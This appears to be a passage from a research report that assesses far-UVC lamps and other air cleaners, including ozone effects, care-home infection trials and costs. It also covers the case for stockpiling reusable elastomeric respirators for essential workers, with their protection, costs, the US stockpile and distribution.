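In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested far-UVC lamps in a small conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour. They judged that one lamp, the number its maker recommends for a room of that size, had no significant effect, although ozone rose by an average of about 2.7 parts per billion relative to the lounge next door. Four stronger lamps raised ozone by about 9.5 parts per billion. The particle count also rose by 16%, but this increase was not significant and came from a single run.

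Background ozone in the office varied between 2 and 20 parts per billion during the day, so the increase from one lamp is small. But that lamp's average intensity was only 0.2 µW/cm², which by the formula is equivalent to fewer than two air changes an hour against mouse norovirus and about 14 against influenza. Robust protection against hardier germs requires more light, which produces more ozone.

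Hosseini Narouei and colleagues advise using the least light that will disinfect the room and ventilating it with more than three air changes an hour. But lamps help most in poorly ventilated rooms, where the ozone they produce also builds up. How much this ozone harms health is uncertain. According to the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, all estimates of harm from added indoor ozone trace back to one 2016 paper about outdoor ozone.

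### Do people catch fewer infections?

*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial to count infections among care-home residents under far-UVC. The trial followed 635 residents of 12 homes in Vejle, Denmark, from November 2024 to April 2025. Ten homes continued usual care, one got lamps in its common rooms, and one got them in common rooms and residents' rooms. The main outcome was infections treated in hospital. A rate ratio of 0.12 means 88% fewer infections than under usual care.

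| | Usual care | Lamps in common rooms | Lamps in common and residents' rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Residents | 470 | 76 | 89 |
| Infections | 600 | 12 | 78 |
| Infections per 10,000 resident-days | 86.2 | 10.4 | 59.1 |
| Rate ratio, adjusted for age (95% interval) | – | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |
| Rate ratio for antibiotic prescriptions | – | 0.52 (0.29–0.96) | 0.83 (0.50–1.37) |

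The 88% drop is hard to attribute to the lamps. The home with more lamps did much worse than the home with fewer, the opposite of what one would expect if the light were responsible. Because each lamp group had only one home, the study can't separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. The home with the best result had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other lamp home cleaned them weekly.

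The types of infection that fell also cast doubt on the result. In the home with lamps only in common rooms, the ratio for respiratory infections was 0.18, so other infections must have fallen even further. Most of the other types counted, such as urinary infections, do not usually spread through the air. The lamps also disinfect surfaces, but urinary infections often come from bacteria that the patient already carries.

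The pooled ratio for the two homes is 0.40, but its interval of 0.15 to 1.1 is compatible with no effect. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which makes the lamps, and the team registered the trial a year after it ended. Kristensen and colleagues treat the results as preliminary and as grounds for a randomised trial.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a randomised trial in Nova Scotia with 550 residents of three care homes, who lived in "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 people. The investigators randomly assigned each neighbourhood to far-UVC lamps or to matching lights that emit no far-UVC, and kept residents and staff from knowing which they had. This design avoids the main faults of the Danish trial. The registry lists the trial as completed, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

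### What other air cleaners achieved

Older ultraviolet lamps have been tested more than far-UVC lamps. They emit 254-nanometre light, which installers must keep away from people, so they clean air only as it passes the lamp. Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses* reports that such lamps, mounted high in classrooms near Philadelphia, sharply reduced the spread of measles in the 1940s.

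A modern randomised trial, *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. The researchers put conventional ultraviolet devices in the corridors, dining rooms and other shared areas of four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two zones and switched the devices on in one zone for six weeks, then in the other after a two-week break. They ran this cycle seven times. Residents had 3.81 respiratory infections per zone per cycle with the devices on and 4.17 with them off. The rate ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.77 to 1.09, so chance could easily explain the difference.

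A second analysis, of the running total of infections over all 110 weeks, found a statistically significant 12.2% reduction with the devices on. In *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026), Shoubridge and Rogers use this result to suggest that such devices could prevent about 23,000 cases a year in Australian care homes. But this analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison, because the team chose it after the trial had begun to run longer than planned and it uses the same infections as the first.

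Portable HEPA filters, which trap particles rather than inactivate germs, did no better in a British trial published in July 2026. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reports on 91 homes and 1,158 residents. The filters were placed in shared areas and bedrooms, and homes with them had as many respiratory infections as homes without.

Those filters may not have cleaned much air. The university describes compliance as high, but the journal paper reports "low intervention adherence", according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* A home counted as compliant if it ran its filters at least 20% of the time, and staff mostly used the lowest setting because of the noise. Two outside experts calculated that the filters provided one or two air changes an hour, while the CDC recommends five. The trial is good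 evidence against handing out small, noisy filters, but it doesn't show much about whether strong air cleaning works. Far-UVC lamps are silent, which should help with compliance, although the Danish team found a few of theirs unplugged.

### Why cleaner air may not mean fewer infections

Lamps can prevent only infections that would have spread through the air in the rooms they light, whereas a respirator can be worn in any room. Residents in the Nova Scotia trial spend three to four hours a day in common areas, but they can also catch a virus in a bedroom, from a carer leaning over them, or by touch. If 30% of infections spread through common-room air and lamps prevent two-thirds of those, total infections fall by only 20%.

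Even in a room lit by far-UVC, infections can fall by less than the amount of live virus does. In a standard model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−d), where *d* is the inhaled dose, in units that reflect how infectious the virus is. At a dose of 3 the chance is 95%, and cutting the dose by two-thirds lowers it only to 63%. At a dose of 0.3, the same cut lowers the chance from 26% to 10%, a fall of nearly two-thirds. Lamps should therefore reduce the risk from brief or weak exposures by a larger proportion than the risk to someone who sits beside a very infectious person all afternoon.

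Advocates of ultraviolet light reply that trials so far have been too small and have covered too little of people's day. Shoubridge and Rogers attribute their non-significant main result to low case numbers and note that they treated only some shared areas. Coverage could matter more than it does in the simple sum, because each prevented infection also prevents those it would have caused.

The Australian trial was indeed too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. It was designed to detect a 50% cut in infections, and detecting a 10% cut would take roughly 30 times as many infections, before allowing for the way cases cluster within a home. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial of conventional ultraviolet light, with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and well-disguised inactive devices for comparison.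 That trial, whose second winter was due to end in April 2026, can also reliably detect only a cut of about 50%. Small trials may well have missed a useful effect, but their results would look much the same if there were none.

### Who will pay for the proof?

Lamp makers have little reason to run a trial large enough to settle whether far-UVC prevents infections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate lamps sold for medical purposes, but an ordinary room lamp needs no federal approval of its effectiveness before sale. *Exploring far-UVC*, a summary of a long research plan by the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, therefore goes too far in saying that the FDA does not oversee the technology. The ACGIH exposure limits are also only recommendations. A company can sell lamps without showing that they prevent infections, though hospitals and schools may hesitate to buy them without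 that evidence. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), Blueprint argues that no for-profit company can afford to produce the evidence that cautious institutions expect.

Blueprint is trying to fill the gap with its EXHALE programme, which offers up to $1 million in charitable grants to measure how well far-UVC inactivates germs in the particles that people breathe out. First results were due by mid-2026, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025), but none seem to be public yet. The results should help resolve the disagreement between chamber and room tests, though the research will measure live germs rather than infections.

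The large infection trial is at a much earlier stage. *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)* (Nnadi, 2026) describes a bid that a researcher was still preparing in January 2026 for Blueprint's "Far-UVC for Infection Reduction" protocol programme. The bid proposed nasal swabs as the main measure, which would catch mild infections that hospital records miss. If Blueprint is still settling the design, the results are probably years away, and so is the proof Esvelt wanted before lamps are installed in every building.

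### What a rollout would cost

Far-UVC lamps have become fairly cheap. Kaufman prices the Aerolamp at $500 and the better-known Krypton-11 at $2,500. Over 11,000 hours, or about five years of working days, the Aerolamp uses about $17 of electricity and its output falls to 70% of its initial level. Treating a 30-square-metre room therefore costs about $517 over five years, or roughly $100 a year, before installation. Over that period, the lamp provides the equivalent of 9.8 air changes an hour on average, while staying within the American exposure limits. Meeting the international limit could require a dimmer lamp, which would raise the cost per air change.

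In a room that size, the lamp and the cheapest good filter both cost about $53 per air change over five years. At full speed, the filter is so loud that people struggle to talk over it, and running it at half speed doubles its cost per air change. Lamps have a larger advantage in big rooms, because light travels further before it hits a wall. Kaufman estimates that in a hall of 20 by 12 metres, each air change costs $230 with the lamp and $848 with the filter at full speed. But one lamp provides only about two air changes an hour in a hall that size, so an installation would need several. Unlike lamps, filters also remove smoke and pollen.

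Esvelt's cost estimate implies about 150 million US workers. Providing one Aerolamp for every four of them would take about 37.5 million lamps and cost $19 billion over five years, or about $94 billion with the more expensive model. It is unclear whether factories could make that many quickly, since manufacturers don't seem to publish their capacity. Kaufman also mentions a new version of the Aerolamp that should be cheaper and have safety certification, which many large buyers would probably want before buying.

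Common infections cost $300 billion a year, on Esvelt's figure, so $19 billion of lamps would pay for themselves over five years if they prevented 1.3% of that cost. If they prevented 9%, the central estimate for the older technology in Australia, they would save about $27 billion a year, seven times their yearly cost over that period. This helps explain the high benefit-to-cost ratios that Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity* attributes to Blueprint's research plan, which are 10 to 1 and possibly 30 to 290 in some settings. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) describes the plan's analyses as preliminary and names upfront cost as an obstacle. These ratios also depend on how many infections the lamps prevent, and the interval around the Australian estimate ran from a 23% cut in infections to a 9% rise.

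## Would stockpiled reusable respirators protect essential workers?

Reusable elastomeric respirators would probably protect essential workers well against an airborne disease, provided workers had them within reach, got a good fit and kept them on. They also cost less to stockpile than N95s, unless the stockpile is meant only for a short emergency with strict rationing. But the US national stockpile holds mostly disposable respirators, and there is little evidence on whether people outside hospitals would wear elastomeric ones for whole shifts.

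### How a respirator protects

Particles get past a respirator through the filter or through gaps between the mask and the face. Good filters stop nearly all particles, so the gaps usually matter more. If 1% of particles pass through the filter and 5% leak around the edge, the wearer breathes in about 6% of the particles in the air, and a perfect filter would only cut this to 5%. A fit test checks the seal, either by asking whether the wearer notices a test substance or by measuring the leakage.

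The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigns each type of respirator a protection factor. A factor of 10 means the wearer should breathe in at most a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air. According to OSHA's *Assigned Protection Factors for the Revised Respiratory Protection Standard* (2009), the factors apply only where the employer runs an effective programme of fit testing, training and maintenance.

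| Respirator | Protection factor | Fit test? |
|---|---|---|
| N95 | 10 | Yes |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 10 | Yes |
| Elastomeric full-face mask | 50 | Yes |
| Powered, loose-fitting | 25 | No |
| Powered, tight half-mask | 50 | Yes |
| Powered, tight full-face mask | 1,000 | Yes |

Powered air-purifying respirators use a fan to blow filtered air to the wearer. Loose-fitting ones suit people with beards or religious headwear, but they are expensive and can be loud.

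OSHA's protection factor of 10 for an elastomeric half-mask is far below the 100-fold protection that Snyder-Beattie described. That figure is what an employer can count on across a workforce, and a well-fitted mask can do much better. Elastomerics probably also protect better than N95s, although OSHA rates the two equally. At a meeting at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a speaker presented models in which elastomerics protected better because they leaked less (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024, *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection*). Elastomerics are also more likely to pass a first fit test and to keep their fit.

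Taking the mask off quickly erodes this advantage. If a worker wears it for a fraction *w* of the time spent in contaminated air, the remaining exposure is:

share of exposure left = (1 − w) + w ÷ protection factor

If a worker wears a mask with a protection factor of 100 for 90% of the time, they still get 10.9% of the exposure they would get without it, so the real protection is about ninefold. With a protection factor of 10 and the same wear time, it is about fivefold. A comfortable mask that people keep on may therefore protect them better than a tighter one they remove to talk.

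### What newer designs add

Many older elastomeric respirators let exhaled air out unfiltered, so an infected wearer can infect other people. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), names two models already on sale that filter both inhaled and exhaled air, the Dentec Comfort-Air Nx and the ElastoMaskPro. Buyers can also get masks with speaking diaphragms or clear facepieces, which make the wearer easier to understand.

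A mask that needs no fit test would help more in an emergency than one that does, especially in workplaces without occupational health staff. Walker and colleagues mention an existing device that measures the pressure difference across a mask, but they treat an instant fit check as something still to be developed. They also want better designs that combine a good fit with eye protection.

Longer-lasting filters are at the prototype stage. CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers* describes a Chinese filter that stopped 99% of particles for a month and 95% over the next two months. Rinsing the filter and exposing it to light restores its charge, but its inventors have not yet shown that it can be mass-produced.

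### Do wearers catch fewer infections?

Two large trials compared N95s with surgical masks among health workers, and neither found a clear difference in infections. *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel* (Radonovich, Simberkoff and colleagues, 2019) studied staff at 137 US outpatient sites. The rate of confirmed influenza per season was 8.2% with N95s and 7.2% with masks. *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers* (Loeb, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2022) followed about 1,000 staff in four countries. COVID-19 infected 9.3% of those assigned N95s and 10.5% of those assigned masks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

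These results give reason not to infer infection rates from filter tests, but they don't show that respirators fail. Both groups wore some protection, so the trials could not measure how much a respirator helps compared with no face covering. Participants wore their assigned equipment mainly around patients, so they could have caught the virus at home or in a break room. Neither trial tested elastomerics, so the evidence for them comes from measurements of particles and fit rather than counts of infections.

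### What happened in hospitals that adopted them

Several US hospital systems have used elastomerics for years, and staff have mostly accepted them. Walker and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers that found a preference for elastomerics over N95s in high-risk situations. In a larger 2021 survey, about half preferred an elastomeric or powered respirator, and difficulty communicating was the most common complaint about elastomerics. Hospitals that already had several types of respirator coped better with the early COVID-19 shortages.

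The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that approves workplace respirators, ran trial projects with five universities and hospital systems. The US Public Health Service's *Enhancing Respiratory Protection* (2026) reports that three organizations new to elastomeric (reusable) respirators quickly trained and fit-tested staff in simulated emergencies. This suggests that hospitals can introduce the masks at short notice, although a simulation cannot reproduce the staff shortages of a real pandemic.

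Storage is also a problem. In *Storage and Availability of Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care*, Hines, Brown and colleagues surveyed 432 workers in one medical system whose employer had assigned them elastomerics. About 35% usually wore something else. Of these workers, 41% said their elastomeric was always available when they needed it, compared with 76% of those who usually wore theirs. A quarter kept it in a car or at home, or did not know where it was.

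Poor storage may have put workers off, but people who dislike a respirator also have less reason to keep it nearby. Only about 21% of elastomeric users answered the survey. Respondents wore a respirator for at most a quarter of their working time, and 44% wore one for no more than 1% of it. The survey therefore provides little evidence about wearing one for a whole shift, which a severe pandemic might require.

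Cleaning also works poorly when hospitals leave it to individuals, according to research that Walker and colleagues describe. Alternatives include a central cleaning department and vending machines where staff drop off used masks and collect clean ones. FAS cites early NIOSH results showing that workers can safely disinfect elastomeric respirators, so the remaining difficulty is probably organising the cleaning.

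### The cost of protecting one worker

An elastomeric respirator costs $20 to $40 and an N95 about $1, according to FAS. For the table, we assume that the elastomeric comes with one set of filters and that a spare set costs $10. Filters and N95s keep for five years and facepieces for ten, so maintaining a stock for 20 years means buying filters and N95s four times and facepieces twice.

| Stock for one worker | Bought once | Maintained for 20 years |
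|---|---|---|
| N95s, one a week for 15 weeks | $15 | $60 |
| N95s, one a week for 40 weeks | $40 | $160 |
| N95s, one a shift for 15 weeks | $75 | $300 |
| N95s, one a shift for 40 weeks | $200 | $800 |
| Elastomeric with a spare set of filters | $30–$50 | $100–$140 |

If a worker uses one N95 per shift, five days a week, an elastomeric respirator pays for itself within six to ten weeks. N95s are cheaper only when workers make each one last a week, which often loosens the seal. Elastomerics also need just 1.5% of the warehouse space. With replacement filters and a spare set, they cost $5 to $7 per worker a year. FAS's estimate of about $3 is roughly the price of a $30 mask spread over ten years and seems to leave out replacement filters. Training, fit testing and cleaning are extra, and an hour of a worker's time could cost as much as the mask.

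The economic argument for reusable respirators dates back to at least 2008, when OSHA proposed that hospitals stockpile either 480 N95s for each high-risk worker, at $240, or one elastomeric respirator with three filters, at $40. The figure of 480 came from four N95s a shift over 120 working days, according to Relias Media's *OSHA proposes a formula for pandemic stockpiles*. Hospital managers objected that elastomerics were hot and uncomfortable and that someone would have to clean them.

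### The cost of protecting everyone who needs it

The United States has 85.15 million essential workers outside health care, according to Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues in *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*. About 55 million of them (65%) work within arm's length of other people. Supplying all 85 million would take 1.3 billion N95s if each worker used one a week in a 15-week pandemic, and 17 billion if each used one a shift in a 40-week pandemic.

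Buying one elastomeric respirator for each of the 85 million workers would cost $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion at FAS's prices. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins center proposed that the government start by buying 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, covering all 85 million workers would cost $4.3 billion, and covering only those in close contact with others would cost $2.8 billion.

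The proposed first purchase is tiny compared with the need. It is meant for frontline hospital staff, who are not among the 85 million, but it would cover only about 1 in 90 of the country's 18 million health workers. It makes sense as a first order for manufacturers and a test of storage and distribution, but it would not keep food and power supplies running. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy whose work Walker and colleagues cite, recommended 58 million elastomerics for the essential workforce. It also recommended that a tenth of government stockpiles be powered respirators, for people who cannot wear a tight mask, and these would raise the cost.

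### What the government has

The Strategic National Stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022. If 85 million workers each used one per shift, that supply would last about six days. More recent totals do not seem to be public. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* describes the stockpile's respirators as overwhelmingly foreign-made disposables. The government does not seem to have announced any large order for reusable elastomeric respirators in 2025 or 2026.

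Money is one reason. The stockpile has no specific mandate to hold protective equipment, and past purchases relied on emergency funds that have run out. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), the budget request from the agency that runs the stockpile, asks for $938 million for the stockpile in 2027, the same as in 2026. Buying $4.3 billion of respirators over ten years would take almost half of that each year, leaving less for vaccines and drugs. The request would also end the main federal grants for hospital preparedness.

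Responsibility is shifting to the states. ASPR's *Stand Ready. Move Fast. Save Lives* says that in 2025 the national stockpile began helping states and localities build their own stockpiles. Local stockpiles could put equipment closer to workers, but FAS reports that many states have been getting rid of protective equipment bought in 2020 as it expires.

NIOSH's approval work has recovered from a disruption in 2025. Layoffs that year affected about 90% of the agency's staff, according to UCSF, and halted work on around 100 applications for protective equipment, according to CBS News. Some staff returned later that year, and the administration reinstated hundreds more in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds*, 2026).

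NIOSH's *eNews* (2026) reports that approval applications have taken an average of 65 days to process since mid-May 2025, down from 100 in 2024. The agency granted 528 approvals in 2025 but 142 in the first half of 2026, though the drop may reflect fewer applications. Of the 142, 87 were for breathing apparatus with its own or piped air, 43 for unpowered particle-filtering respirators and 11 for powered ones (NIOSH, 2026). NIOSH approval no longer looks like the main obstacle to a stockpile, although new designs for hospitals may also need FDA clearance.

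### Getting respirators to workers in time

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the national stockpile sent three-quarters of its N95s to state health departments, which passed them on to hospitals. Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues report in *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* that some were different models from the ones hospital staff had trained and passed fit tests on. A central store of elastomeric respirators could have the same problem, and sequencing may give only a few days' warning in which to fix it.

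FAS therefore proposes that workplaces store at least one reusable respirator for every critical worker. Agencies would make this a condition of federal preparedness funding, and OSHA could require it of other employers. A mask takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug, and staff could find their size and practise using it before an emergency. Employers could instead pay a distributor to hold the masks or a manufacturer to promise rapid production, but then workers might have to wait. Workplace stores are the most convincing answer to the distribution problem, although they depend on employers checking and replacing equipment that they may not use for decades.

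Regulations require employers to arrange a medical evaluation and a fit test for anyone who must wear an elastomeric on the job. OSHA (2026) has reopened comments on a proposal to drop some medical requirements, but only for disposables and loose-fitting powered respirators. AIHA's *Some Movement on OSHA Proposals to Amend Respiratory Protection Requirements* (2026) reports that OSHA's construction advisory committee opposed the change. If OSHA adopts it, employers will have more paperwork for elastomerics than for N95s. FAS wants OSHA to announce in advance which rules it would relax in a pandemic. This would let employers plan without weakening everyday protection.

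Some workers may refuse to wear respirators. Participants at the Johns Hopkins meeting acknowledged public opposition and suggested using respirators in ordinary years, against wildfire smoke or seasonal flu, so that people get used to them. This might help. The surveys of acceptance covered health workers, who are already used to protective equipment, so the results are a poor guide to how many cashiers or bus drivers would agree to wear respirators.

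Stockpiled respirators also age. Greenawald, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a methodology to collect empirical data that informs policy and practices*, counted about 53 million respirators in 20 US stockpiles and found that 69% had been there for five to ten years. In November 2026 NIOSH published advice on testing old stock, summarised in Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026). Managers without a sampling expert can pick 40 respirators at random from each production lot and have a laboratory test their breathing resistance and filtration. If all 40 pass, managers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the lot would fail. The procedure is for N95s and does not test how well they seal to a face.

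Filters could run short next. Manufacturers need about three months or more to raise production, according to Greenawald and colleagues, and a severe pandemic could keep up to 40% of their workers at home. If one set of filters lasts six months, as Snyder-Beattie says, a worker with an elastomeric respirator could get through those three months without spares, whereas a worker using one N95 a shift would need about 65. Once the first sets wore out, 85 million workers would need 85 million new sets every six months. FAS suggests that federally funded factories keep enough reusable respirators for their own workers, including those they would hire to meet the surge in demand.
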